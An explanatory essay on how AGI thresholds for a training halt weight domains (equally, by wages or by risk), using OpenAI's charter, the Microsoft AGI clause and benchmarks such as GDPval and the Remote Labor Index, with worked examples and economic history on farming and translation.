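# Weighting domains in thresholds for general AI: equally, by economic value or by risk

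## What a generality threshold is and how weights enter it

An AI system meets a generality threshold when it is good enough in enough domains. A domain is any field of ability or work that testers can score separately, such as mathematics, accounting or virology. These thresholds matter most in proposals for a halt, meaning an agreed stop to training more capable AI systems. Some supporters want the halt to begin when AI reaches a certain breadth of ability. They may have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of tasks, or superintelligence, which greatly exceeds humans in virtually all domains.

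Definitions of AGI differ on which tasks count and how many. *AGI*, a short briefing from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, describes the common definition as covering "the vast majority of cognitive tasks". *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) describes a system at least as capable as a human "at most tasks", and OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work". None of these phrases gives a number. This matters little in a dictionary, but a decision to halt requires a yes-or-no answer about whether a particular system meets the definition on a particular day.

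### Halts that wait for a capability

Many halt proposals avoid the problem by counting computation. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, a computer's arithmetic steps), and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" on the same principle. An inspector can estimate the number of operations in a training run before it starts, but nobody can do the same for the resulting model's abilities. According to the review of treaty proposals in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), the campaign group PauseAI included expected capabilities in its threshold but conceded that they are hard to predict and that the rule may be hard to enforce.

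The case for watching ability anyway is that computation is only a proxy for it. METR credits recent progress to better algorithms as well as larger training runs, and a better algorithm gets more ability out of the same computation. Under a capability-triggered halt, testers score a system, and if the score reaches an agreed level, developers stop training anything stronger.

That score is hard to produce because abilities such as accounting, teaching and breaking into computers have no common unit. Testers usually compare the system with people in each domain and record a percentile, which depends on the people chosen. Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so they would compare its English writing with that of people fluent in English. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a later Google DeepMind proposal by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026),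 uses a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. An AI that is mediocre by accountants' standards would rank highly at accounting in that sample, because most people in it are not accountants.

### The choices inside "better than humans in most domains"

Suppose the testers have settled all that and each domain has a score. Three choices remain: which domains go on the list, how much each one counts, and what share of the total is enough. A single formula holds all of them:

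S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ = Σ wᵢsᵢ, and the system meets the threshold when S ≥ q.

Here n is the number of domains on the list, sᵢ is the system's score in domain i, and wᵢ is that domain's weight, the share of the total score it can contribute. The weights sum to 100%. The number q is the share of the total score required.

The scores can be pass/fail or graded. If sᵢ is 1 when the system beats the human standard and 0 when it does not, S is the weighted share of domains in which the system passes, which is the closest match to the ordinary sense of "most domains". If sᵢ is a percentile, S is a weighted average of percentiles. The two versions can give very different results. If the pass mark is the median human, a system at the 49th percentile in every domain scores 0% on the pass/fail version and 49% on the graded one.

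Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks belong on the list, what proportion a system must master and whether some tasks should be compulsory. They expect the proportion to be very high but probably short of 100%, since individual people are generally intelligent without being reliable at everything, and they decline to name a figure. They don't discuss how much each task should count. If a test simply counts passes, every task weighs the same, so a test with fifty coding tasks and five teaching tasks counts coding ten times as heavily as teaching. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) instead grades breadth in levels, up to an agent that can do every human cognitive task in every domain. A halt would still need a threshold somewhere on any such scale.

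*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026), a single-author preprint, states this point mathematically. It defines generality as a system's expected performance on tasks drawn at random from a chosen distribution. If the tasks fall into a finite list of domains, the probability of drawing each domain is its weight, and the expected performance is S. A system is therefore general only relative to a distribution, and "AGI" is undefined without one. Majumdar also proves that arbitrarily small changes in the distribution can make a system no longer count as AGI. With a weighted average, however, moving one percentage point of weight from one domain to another changes S by at most one point, so small disagreements over weights matter only for systems whose S is close to q. Large disagreements can affect many more systems, and the main schemes for setting weights differ greatly.

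### Equal, economic and risk weights

Equal weighting gives every listed domain the same weight. It treats breadth as the thing that matters, with no ability more important than another.

Economic-value weighting sets a domain's weight by its share of wages, spending or output. The usual measure is an occupation's wage bill, the number of workers times their average pay. A RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which language models drafted and researchers checked, defines AGI by "most economically valuable work" but also requires "a wide range of domains". This definition combines economic weighting with a breadth requirement, but gives no number for either. Morris and colleagues object that artistic creativity and emotional intelligence may have no well-defined price, though they acknowledge that some of their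 value shows up indirectly, in book sales or in the success of a chief executive.

Under risk weighting, a domain's weight depends on the harm that mastering it could cause or the power it could give. METR's list of dangers includes biological weapons, cyber offence and mass manipulation. Few people earn a salary in these fields, so they have almost no effect on a wage-weighted score.

An invented example with four domains shows how far the results diverge. System A has mastered only cyberattack and pathogen design, and System B only accounting and teaching.

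| Domain | Equal weight | Wage weight | Risk weight | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting | 25% | 49% | 5% | 0 | 1 |
| Teaching | 25% | 49% | 5% | 0 | 1 |
| Cyberattack | 25% | 1.5% | 45% | 1 | 0 |
| Pathogen design | 25% | 0.5% | 45% | 1 | 0 |
| **Score of System A** | **50%** | **2%** | **90%** | | |
| **Score of System B** | **50%** | **98%** | **10%** | | |

The two systems score the same under equal weighting, but wage weights and risk weights rank them in opposite orders. With q at 80%, a wage-weighted threshold would halt work after the accountant-teacher but not after the system that designs pathogens, which scores 2%. A risk-weighted threshold would do the reverse, and an equally weighted one would not halt work after either. With q at 50%, an equally weighted threshold would halt work after both, and the wage-weighted and risk-weighted results would not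 change.

Equal weights also depend on how the list divides the domains. If accounting is split into bookkeeping and auditing, there are five domains at 20% each, and System B now scores 60% and System A 40%, although neither system has changed. Wage weights avoid this problem because the wage bills of bookkeepers and auditors still add up to 49%.

The example is deliberately extreme. The choice of weights matters because current AI systems have jagged profiles, meaning their ability varies widely across domains. The more jagged the profile, the more the verdict depends on the weights. If a system had the same score in every domain, S would equal that score under any weights.

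### Averages and single triggers

All three weightings share a property that has nothing to do with the particular numbers. They are forms of compensatory scoring, in which strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, attacks exactly this feature of the equally weighted ten-domain score that other researchers had proposed. A system could fail completely at memory and still look general on average. Fourati's alternative is a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p:

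Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

At p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p falls, weak domains lower the result more. The formula approaches the geometric mean as p nears 0, equals the harmonic mean at p = −1, and gives the system's worst score at minus infinity. Systems A and B both score 50% at p = 1, but they score practically nothing with the geometric mean or any negative p, because each has two domains at zero.

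That is a sensible way to reserve the word "general" for balanced systems. It could be dangerous as the trigger for a halt, because a system that was superb at designing pathogens would not trigger it as long as the system could not teach. For a halt aimed at danger, there is reason to do the opposite and raise p towards plus infinity, outside the range Fourati uses. The result then approaches the system's best score, so one high score is enough to trigger the halt.

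The any-one rule works on that principle. A system meets it when any listed capability reaches its limit, regardless of how the system performs in other domains. If the list contains cyberattack and pathogen design, System A triggers the halt on both and System B on neither. The list replaces the weights and q, since a domain on it can trigger the halt alone and a domain left off it has no effect.

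The closest thing to the any-one rule in practice is the safety framework that an AI company publishes for its most capable models. These frameworks name specific capabilities that oblige the company to act, for instance by pausing deployment. The workshop paper *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds their limits largely qualitative. "Meaningful uplift" towards a biological weapon identifies the right concern but doesn't give a quantity that anyone could enforce. The any-one rule therefore replaces disagreement over weights with disagreement over the limit for each capability.

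Burnell and colleagues propose testing ten mental faculties, including attention, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and publishing the profile of scores without combining them into a total. A system above the human median on all ten would be likely to do well in many real situations, while one below it on any faculty would probably struggle in some. Under this reading, a system has to be strong in every faculty, the opposite of the any-one rule, and no weights between faculties are needed. Weights still enter within each faculty, because its score has to combine results from many tasks. The simplest method the researchers mention is to add those results.

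Fourati argues that abilities depend on one another, as reasoning depends on working memory, so the weakest one can limit the whole system. This is a fair objection to judging abilities one at a time. A system that does very well on a virology exam but loses track of any plan after an hour may be much less dangerous than its exam result suggests. An any-one rule can meet this objection only if testers test the complete dangerous task, not just the knowledge behind it.

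The weighted sum does worse with combinations of skills. Morris and colleagues warn that combining strong chemical engineering with weak ethical reasoning may be dangerous, so the order in which a system gains skills matters for safety. In the formula, improving any skill with a positive weight raises S, so a system that gained sound ethical judgement would move closer to the halt even if the gain made it safer.

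### Why a weight is also a value judgement

Part of a weight can be measured. A statistical office can work out what accountants earn in a year, but not whether earnings are the right thing to count. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, explain the difference by calling intelligence a "thick" concept, a philosophical term for one that both describes behaviour and judges it to be good or desirable. The concept of AGI does both too, so a definition based on economically valuable work assumes that other work is worth less. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, go further and call the primacy of economic value contentious on engineering as well as social grounds.

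Equal weights don't avoid this, because somebody still has to choose which domains to list. People also don't stick to equal weights when they talk about progress. *Unsocial Intelligence* cites two prominent AI researchers who wrote in 2023 that language models had already achieved "the most important parts of AGI". Models at the time were poor at arithmetic and factual accuracy, so the researchers must have considered those abilities less important, but they did not explain why.

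Risk weights depend on a prior view of which harms matter, although they look more objective because they refer to harm. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that the best standard for assessing risk may not be the best one for measuring progress, and that people who worry most about human extinction would set it differently from people who worry about the harm AI is doing now. Someone worried about extinction would choose the example's 45% weight on pathogen design. Once people agree on what a halt is supposed to prevent, evidence can show that a given weight is too high or too low for that purpose, but it cannot determine what the purpose should be.

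*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) concludes that whoever sets the working definition of AGI also sets when regulation begins. The paper tests the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held under only one of five families of definition, the one based on task performance. The economic family gave no clear result without data on AI replacing workers, and the claim did not hold under the other three. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, so the exact verdicts deserve some caution, but the spread is hard to attribute to one person's scoring. The paper recommends auditing every proposed definition for who wrote it, who gains from it, who certifies the result and who may revise it later. Such an audit would count against letting an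 AI company set the weights that determine when it must halt, because the company would have a stake in the result.

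## OpenAI's "most economically valuable work" and the GDPval test

The best-known economic definition of AGI comes from OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter also promises that if another project that takes safety seriously comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years, and estimating that chance requires knowing what counts as AGI.

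OpenAI has not always used the economic wording. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses the phrase "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which doesn't mention work or money. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), restates the mission of making AGI benefit everyone but does not define AGI.

### What "most" could count

"Most" presumably means more than half, but the charter gives no unit. The unit could be tasks, hours worked, occupations, wages or the value of output. An invented economy of 100 workers, who all work the same hours, shows how much the choice matters. Suppose an AI system outperforms only the accountants and the software developers.

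| Occupation | Workers | Average pay | Wage bill | Value of output | Distinct tasks | Does the AI outperform them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care workers | 40 | $30,000 | $1.2m | $1.5m | 20 | No |
| Drivers | 20 | $40,000 | $0.8m | $2.0m | 10 | No |
| Cooks | 10 | $30,000 | $0.3m | $1.0m | 15 | No |
| Accountants | 20 | $90,000 | $1.8m | $2.0m | 30 | Yes |
| Software developers | 10 | $150,000 | $1.5m | $2.0m | 25 | Yes |
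| **Share where the AI outperforms** | **30%** | | **59%** | **47%** | **55%** | **40% of occupations** |

The system is AGI if we measure work by wages or tasks, but not if we measure it by hours, occupations or output. Output gives a lower figure than wages because the value of a delivery or a meal includes a return on the lorry or the kitchen, and the drivers and cooks in this example use more equipment than the accountants do.

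Measuring work in hours shows how much of people's working time a machine could take over, and measuring it in wages shows how much of their income is exposed. Counting tasks has the same weakness as any equal weighting, because the result depends on how finely the list divides the work.

The verdict also depends on what counts as work. If only work done on a computer counts, the care workers, drivers and cooks are excluded and the system scores 100% whichever unit is used. None of the wage figures include unpaid work, such as looking after one's own children.

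### The $100 billion profit test

For several years, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI depended on the meaning of AGI. Microsoft invested in OpenAI from 2019 and received rights to its technology, which would lapse if OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the clause through company announcements and press reports. In December 2024, The Information reported that the companies had agreed in 2023 to count AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The companies had not disclosed the agreement, and The Information based its report on documents OpenAI had given to investors.

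A profit test supplies the missing unit but no longer measures breadth. A company could earn $100 billion from a system that only writes software, while a system that did every job well might earn very little if competitors sold the same thing cheaply. A system that could design pathogens but had no lawful customers would add nothing to the total.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified a declaration or through 2030, whichever came first. A joint statement in February 2026 left both the definition of AGI and this process unchanged.

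Two months later the arrangement appears to have ended. Under the terms that OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27, Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence through 2032, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison, the news site The Decoder and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) all infer from the new wording that the clause is gone. Neither company explicitly announced its repeal, but it is hard to see what else the quoted phrase could mean.

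While the clause was in force, OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one. The audit that Aguilera Briones recommends is meant to expose such conflicts of interest. If a declaration triggered a halt, the developer would have an incentive to declare late, because declaring would stop its most valuable work. The verification panel is therefore the part of the contract most worth copying, and the profit test is the least.

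### What economic weights are good for

A better economic threshold would keep the separate domains and weight them by pay. This has an advantage over a list of mental abilities because it measures something that matters to people outside AI research. If an AI system can do the work that earns 60% of all wages, many people's incomes are at risk, whether or not anyone would call the system intelligent.

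The data for economic weights are also unusually good. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes employment and pay for hundreds of occupations, and it had no stake in the AGI debate when it designed its categories. Anyone can repeat the calculation and check it for errors, which is true of few other proposed weights and certainly not of risk weights.

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) argue in *GDPval*, which introduces OpenAI's test of AI systems on professional work, that adoption figures and GDP growth show a technology's effects late, since electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy. A direct test of whether a system can do paid work gives earlier notice. If a halt depended on actual job losses, its threshold would be met long after the system existed.

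The main objection is that market value is not a cognitive property. An occupation's total wages depend partly on how many people do the job, which is unrelated to how hard the job is. In the figures that Patwardhan and colleagues use, registered nurses in the United States earn a total of $323 billion a year, while nurse practitioners, who have more training but are far fewer, earn $41 billion. Average pay is also an imperfect measure of ability, because licensing rules, unions and local shortages affect it. A wage-weighted score can change while the AI stays the same, because pay and employment shift when work gets cheaper.

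This objection is decisive if the purpose is to measure intelligence, but much weaker if it is to anticipate unemployment, because the number of people in each job then matters.

### How GDPval chooses its work

GDPval is the most developed attempt to test AI on something like the charter's "most economically valuable work", although its researchers present it as a measure of performance on valuable tasks, not as a test for AGI. They chose the work in several stages.

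To build GDPval, OpenAI first selected the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024. Real estate was the largest at 13.8% and information the smallest at 5.4%. Together, the nine make up about 76% of GDP.

Next, they assigned each occupation to the sector employing most of its workers and calculated the occupation's total wages. For jobs with only an hourly wage, they assumed a working year of 2,080 hours. They also removed 70 catch-all categories whose names end in "All Other", reducing the official list from 831 occupations to 761.

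The researchers then filtered for computer-based work. O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database, lists the tasks in each occupation. The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label every task as digital or not, and they weighted the tasks by relevance, importance and frequency. They kept an occupation if at least 60% of its tasks, by weight, were digital. From those, they took the five occupations with the highest total pay in each sector. The retail list has only four, which gives 44 occupations. Workers in these occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

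Occupations are ranked within each sector, so the total pay needed to make the list varies widely. The fifth-place occupation in professional services was project management specialists, who earn a combined $108.77 billion, while in real estate it was concierges, who earn $1.80 billion. A digital occupation with total pay of $100 billion would have missed the list in professional services but easily ranked first in real estate.

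The method also mixes two of the possible meanings of "most". OpenAI selected sectors by the value of their output, and occupations within each sector by wages. Real estate contributes more to GDP than professional services do (13.8% against 8.1%), but workers in its five listed occupations earn $62 billion a year, compared with $741 billion for the five in professional services.

OpenAI recruited professionals to write the tasks, requiring at least four years of experience in the occupation; the average was fourteen. They based each task on real work and supplied a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a report, spreadsheet or engineering drawing. Each task then went through an average of five human reviews. The full set contains 1,320 tasks, of which OpenAI published 220 as the "gold subset".

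### Wages select the occupations but do not weight the score

Those totals come to 30 tasks per occupation in the full set and five in the public subset. GDPval uses economic value to choose its occupations, but Patwardhan and colleagues describe no adjustment for pay when they calculate a model's score. Each occupation therefore counts equally, for 1/44 of the tasks (2.3%), however much its workers earn.

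| Occupation | Total pay per year | Share of the $3 trillion | Share of GDPval's tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| General and operations managers | $477.16bn | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| Registered nurses | $323.05bn | 10.8% | 2.3% |
| Software developers | $239.18bn | 8.0% | 2.3% |
| Editors | $8.18bn | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Concierges | $1.80bn | 0.06% | 2.3% |

Concierges count for almost forty times their share of pay on GDPval, and general managers for about a seventh of theirs. If "most" means more than half, weighting occupations by pay instead can change whether a model passes. Seven occupations earn 53% of the $3 trillion: the managers, nurses and developers in the table, plus financial managers, lawyers, accountants and customer service representatives. A model that won every task in those seven and lost all the others would score 16% on GDPval but 53% by pay. A model with the opposite results would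 score 84% on GDPval but 47% by pay.

Equal counting is reasonable for a test meant to show where AI is improving, because a pay-weighted score would mostly reflect a few occupations. But it means that a GDPval score of 50% would not show that a system can do half of the economically valuable work, even within the 44 occupations.

OpenAI could publish a version of GDPval weighted by dollar value. It has already estimated a value for every task by multiplying the time the task takes by the median hourly wage for the occupation. In the public subset, these values run from $12.59 to $4,114.20. Using them would produce another set of weights, though, because the value of doing a task once doesn't measure how often the task needs doing.

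### What a GDPval score means

To score a model, an expert in the relevant occupation receives the request, the reference files and two or more finished products, one of them by a human professional. The expert ranks the products without being told who made them. Each comparison takes more than an hour on average. For the main results, each model attempted every public task three times, and three people judged each attempt.

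The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. Two human experts judging the same work agreed 71% of the time, so a difference of a few points between models means little.

Claude Opus 4.1, from the AI company Anthropic, scored highest in 2025. Experts judged 47.6% of its work to be at least as good as the professional's. In the researchers' cost analysis, the win rate was 12.5% for GPT-4o and 39.0% for GPT-5, and OpenAI's models improved roughly linearly over the period. Several generations of models have appeared since, so these results are a poor guide to the best systems of late 2026.

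A GDPval score near 50% falls short of the charter's definition, even though it looks close to "most". The score includes ties, whereas the charter requires systems to outperform humans. The test also leaves out manual work, tasks that involve talking to colleagues, and jobs that depend on proprietary software or unwritten knowledge.

The biggest gap between GDPval and OpenAI's charter is autonomy. The charter's definition requires "highly autonomous" systems, but GDPval gives the model nearly everything it needs in one request. When the researchers cut the requests to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse and had trouble working out the context. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect higher scores on such tests to correlate with real usefulness, but say the tasks are too well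 defined and self-contained for a high score to imply that AI can take over a whole profession.

The researchers' own cost estimates show how far a good score can be from replacing a worker. Suppose a professional asks the model for a draft, checks it and redoes the task from scratch if the draft isn't good enough. The expected time is

T = M + R + (1 − w)H,

where M is the model's time, R is the time needed to check its work, w is the model's win rate and H is the time a professional needs alone. For GPT-5, M is about 4.5 minutes, R is 109 minutes, w is 39% and H is 404 minutes. T comes to about 360 minutes. GPT-5 works some 90 times as fast as the professional, but using it this way saves only about 11% of the professional's time. The formula is somewhat pessimistic, because a professional could often repair a flawed draft instead of starting again. Even so, most of the economic gain depends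 on whether anyone still has to check the work.

For a threshold based on risk, the severity of failures matters too. Experts reviewed tasks that GPT-5 had lost and rated about 3% of the failures catastrophic, for example because the model gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud. They most often rated the model's work acceptable but weaker than the human's. A win rate counts both kinds of failure equally, as losses. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their cost estimates also omit catastrophic mistakes, which can be disproportionately expensive in some fields.

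### Tests that report dollars earned

Other tests use money in the score itself. OpenAI's *Introducing the SWE-Lancer benchmark* (2025) presents more than 1,400 software jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork. Clients had paid a total of $1 million for these jobs. Some are programming jobs, which automated tests check from end to end. In others, the model chooses between competing technical proposals and succeeds if it picks the one the original manager picked.

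SWE-Lancer reports both the share of jobs a model completes and the share of the money it earns. The two shares can differ widely because prices range from $50 for a small bug fix to $32,000 for a new feature. A model would have to complete 640 fixes at $50 to earn as much as it would from that one feature. Those fixes would make up nearly half the test's jobs but only 3.2% of its dollar value. The conference paper *SWE-Lancer* reports that the models available in early 2025 could not complete most of the jobs.

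*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to a wider range of freelance work. It uses 240 complete projects, including product design, architecture, video and data analysis. Most came from freelancers who sold the researchers samples of past work. Each project includes the client's brief, the files the freelancer received, the finished product and its cost. The average cost was $632.60 and the median $200, so a minority of expensive projects account for much of the total cost.

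The main measure is the automation rate, the percentage of projects in which human judges consider the AI's product at least as good as the freelancer's. The index also reports dollars earned and autoflation, the fall in the total cost of all the projects when a client uses the cheapest method that works for each one. The public leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, describes a slightly different cost measure, the average percentage saving across projects.

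These measures can give very different impressions of the same system. Suppose a human would charge $100, $200 and $700 for three hypothetical projects, and an AI completes the two cheaper ones for $10 each but fails the third.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automation rate | 2 of 3 projects | 67% |
| Average saving per project | (90% + 95% + 0%) / 3 | 62% |
| Dollars earned | $300 of $1,000 | 30% |
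| Autoflation | 1 − ($10 + $10 + $700) / $1,000 | 28% |

The top two measures weight every project equally, and the other two weight projects by price. Whether this AI can do "most" of the work depends on that choice.

The best system completed 2.5% of projects when the index launched in October 2025. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% less than a year later, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. An earlier figure of 16.1% for Fable 5 covered only 218 of the 240 projects because, according to The Decoder, the US government restricted access to the model before testing was complete. These are all automation rates, so a $50 project counts as much as a $10,000 one.

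Comparing GDPval with the Remote Labor Index suggests that the choice of tasks can matter even more than the weights. Both tests are meant to measure economically valuable work on a computer, but GPT-5 had a win rate of 39.0% on GDPval and an automation rate of 1.67% on the Remote Labor Index. The Remote Labor Index's freelance projects take a human 28.9 hours on average, against about seven for a GDPval task, and include far more design, video and 3D modelling. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval's tasks as the kinds of writing, searching and administration that many professions share. A system could therefore be close to the threshold for a halt on one test and far from it on the other.

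Task length doesn't fully explain the difference between the GDPval and Remote Labor Index results. GDPval's win rates fall as tasks get longer, but success rates on the Remote Labor Index stay flat or rise slightly. AI still can't complete some projects that take a professional little time, such as transcribing music, while current models finish some programming and digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. Weighting tasks by human hours would therefore be a poor way to give difficult work more weight.

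Both tests also rely on human judges, who are slow. The Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge, tuned to match human verdicts on earlier models. It gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, almost three times the 6.25% from human judges. Only the AI judge's score would have triggered a halt set at 15%. OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval comes closer to human judgement, agreeing with the experts 66% of the time, but OpenAI doesn't treat it as a full substitute for them.

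### Why dangerous skills have small wage bills

When a threshold is meant to trigger a halt, the weight on dangerous abilities matters most. GDPval's 44 occupations leave out three that are close to the dangers people usually have in mind: microbiologists, who know how pathogens work; information security analysts, who know how attackers get into computers; and computer research scientists, who do the kind of work that could help AI systems build stronger successors.

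An occupation's share of the national wage bill is its total pay divided by the total pay of all workers. GDPval's selection rule caps that share for two of the three groups, the security analysts and the research scientists, assuming they passed the digital filter. Any digital occupation left off the list in one of the nine sectors cannot earn more in total than the lowest-earning occupation listed for its sector. The highest of these cut-offs is $108.77 billion, in professional services. Each group's total pay is therefore at most 3.6% of the $3 trillion earned by the 44 listed occupations, and a smaller share of the national wage bill, which also includes everyone outside those occupations.

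The real shares are probably far below that ceiling. A profession of 20,000 people who earn an average of $100,000 has a wage bill of $2 billion, which is roughly the same as the concierges' and 0.07% of the $3 trillion. With ten times as many people, its share would be 0.7%. These round numbers illustrate the scale, and calculating the exact shares requires the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures for each occupation.

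GDPval excludes some dangerous work before considering pay. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to find weak points in their systems by breaking into them, belong to the official category "Computer Occupations, All Other", and GDPval removes every "All Other" category. The digital filter could also exclude microbiologists, because it removes any occupation in which more than 40% of the weighted tasks are done away from a computer, for example at a laboratory bench.

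There are good reasons to expect small wage bills and large potential harm to go together. A wage bill reflects how much of an activity employers are willing to pay for. Society needs millions of nurses because each can look after only a few patients at a time, but it needs far fewer virologists because one discovery can be used everywhere. Harm can spread in the same way. Pathogens reproduce and malicious software can be copied, so a single success may affect millions of people, and the damage depends very little on how many people work in the field.

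Wages also reflect what an employer gains from work, but not what others might lose. An employer pays a microbiologist for useful research, but the salary doesn't account for the risk that the same knowledge could help someone start an epidemic. Official employment statistics leave out work on illegal weapons entirely.

The scarcity of experts may offer some protection. If only a few thousand people can do something dangerous, most of those who would like to do it can't get the help they need. That protection would disappear if an AI system had the same skill, because its owner could run as many copies as their computers allowed. Yet the score would give the skill almost no weight, because with so few experts, their total wages are small.

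OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, gives two examples of new risks that no company can handle alone: models that make it easier to create a new pathogen, and models with growing skill in cybersecurity. But weighting domains by pay would give pathogen creation almost no influence on whether a system counts as AGI under the charter's definition.

The strongest reply is that abilities tend to improve together. Software developers, who earn $239 billion a year in total, are on GDPval's list, and an AI that writes excellent software is likely to be better at finding security flaws too. A system that outperformed humans at most paid work would probably know a good deal of biology. An economic threshold might therefore catch dangerous systems indirectly. But it would still miss a system as lopsided as the pathogen-designing System A in the earlier example, and the gap between GPT-5's results on the two tests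 suggests that AI systems' abilities were very uneven in 2025.

Weighting by pay works much better for dangers that come through the labour market. If the worry is that most people could lose their income, or that the AI's owners could do without their work, large occupations should get large weights, and a virologist's job should count no more than any other job with the same salary.

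## Farming, translation and how wage weights shift when work gets cheap

Weighting domains by pay requires choosing which year's pay to use. That choice can determine whether a system ever meets the threshold, because a kind of work accounts for a smaller share of total pay once machines do it cheaply. Farming is the clearest historical example. More than half of England's workers once worked in agriculture, and only one or two in a hundred do now. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones describe farming's share of both employment and GDP as "falling toward zero".

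If we weight tasks by wages in that earlier England, modern farm machines outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which is how OpenAI's charter defines AGI, apart from its autonomy requirement. If we use today's wages, the same machines outperform humans at a percent or two of that work. The old weights give an absurd result, since nobody would call a combine harvester AGI. But today's weights don't reflect the fact that machines took over most of what people used to do.

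The AI researcher Togelius (2024), in *On the "economic definition" of AGI*, uses this history to object to the whole definition. He argues that once a technology outperforms people at most valuable work, that work becomes less valuable and people find something else to do. Nobody a thousand years ago could have predicted that their descendants would be financial controllers or rheumatologists. He finds it preposterous to claim that any technology would outperform people at whatever work they invent in response to it. He also argues that a language model sent to the distant past, with a computer and a large battery, could not milk cows or bring in the harvest, and that an economy of farmers can support only a few advisers. The definition is therefore relative to a time and a culture.

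Togelius is right about the past, but his prediction rests on machines, such as harvesters, that could each do only a few things and couldn't learn new jobs. An AI system that learned new jobs as quickly as people do would also compete for the new work, so the wages lost to automation wouldn't move to other human jobs. We can't tell from the history of farming whether AI will reach that point, but until it does, pay will probably keep moving to work that machines do badly.

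### Wages and spending can move in opposite directions

"Economic value" can mean what people earn in a domain or what buyers spend on its output. The two are related:

human wage bill = spending on the domain × the share of that spending that goes to human workers.

When machines do all the work, the last term is zero. The domain's wage weight is then zero too, however much of its output people buy. Its spending weight depends on how buyers respond to the lower price. Economists often describe that response with the following formula:

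spending share of domain i ∝ aᵢ × pᵢ^(1−σ)

Here pᵢ is the price of the domain's output, and aᵢ reflects how much buyers want it when all prices are equal. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how readily buyers switch towards whatever has become cheaper. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so each domain's percentage is its result divided by the total for all domains.

Suppose a domain accounts for 20% of spending and its price falls tenfold while other prices stay the same. If σ is 0.5, the domain's weight of 20 is multiplied by 0.1^0.5, or about 0.32, which gives 6.3. The other domains' combined weight is still 80, so the domain's new share is 6.3 / 86.3, or about 7%. If σ is 2, the multiplier is 0.1^(−1), or 10, so the domain's weight rises to 200 and its share to 200 / 280, or about 71%.

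| How readily buyers switch (σ) | Share of spending before | Share after a tenfold price fall | Amount bought, if total spending stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (not at all) | 20% | 2.4% | 1.2 times as much |
| 0.5 | 20% | 7.3% | 3.7 times as much |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 10 times as much |
| 2 | 20% | 71% | 36 times as much |

The same technical advance can shrink a domain from a fifth of the economy to almost nothing or expand it to nearly three-quarters. The amount bought rises in every row, even where the share falls.

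Food has a low σ, since people don't eat ten times as much when bread is cheap. Income also matters, but the formula leaves it out. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) draws on work by the economist James Bessen to explain that as households get richer, they may not want more fridges or cars but probably do want more health care. Farming's share of spending has shrunk both because food became cheaper and because people became richer.

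### What happened to translators

Machines became useful at translation earlier than at most other office work, so translation offers a longer record than other recent cases. Llanos-Paredes and the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after 2010, when Google Translate came out as an app. Translator employment was lower where people used the app more. Frey estimates that about 28,000 more translator jobs would otherwise have been created between 2010 and 2023. In CNN Portugal's *A Inteligência Artificial está a tirar-me o emprego* (2026), he says that this is not yet a story of mass displacement, though he thinks it very likely to become one.

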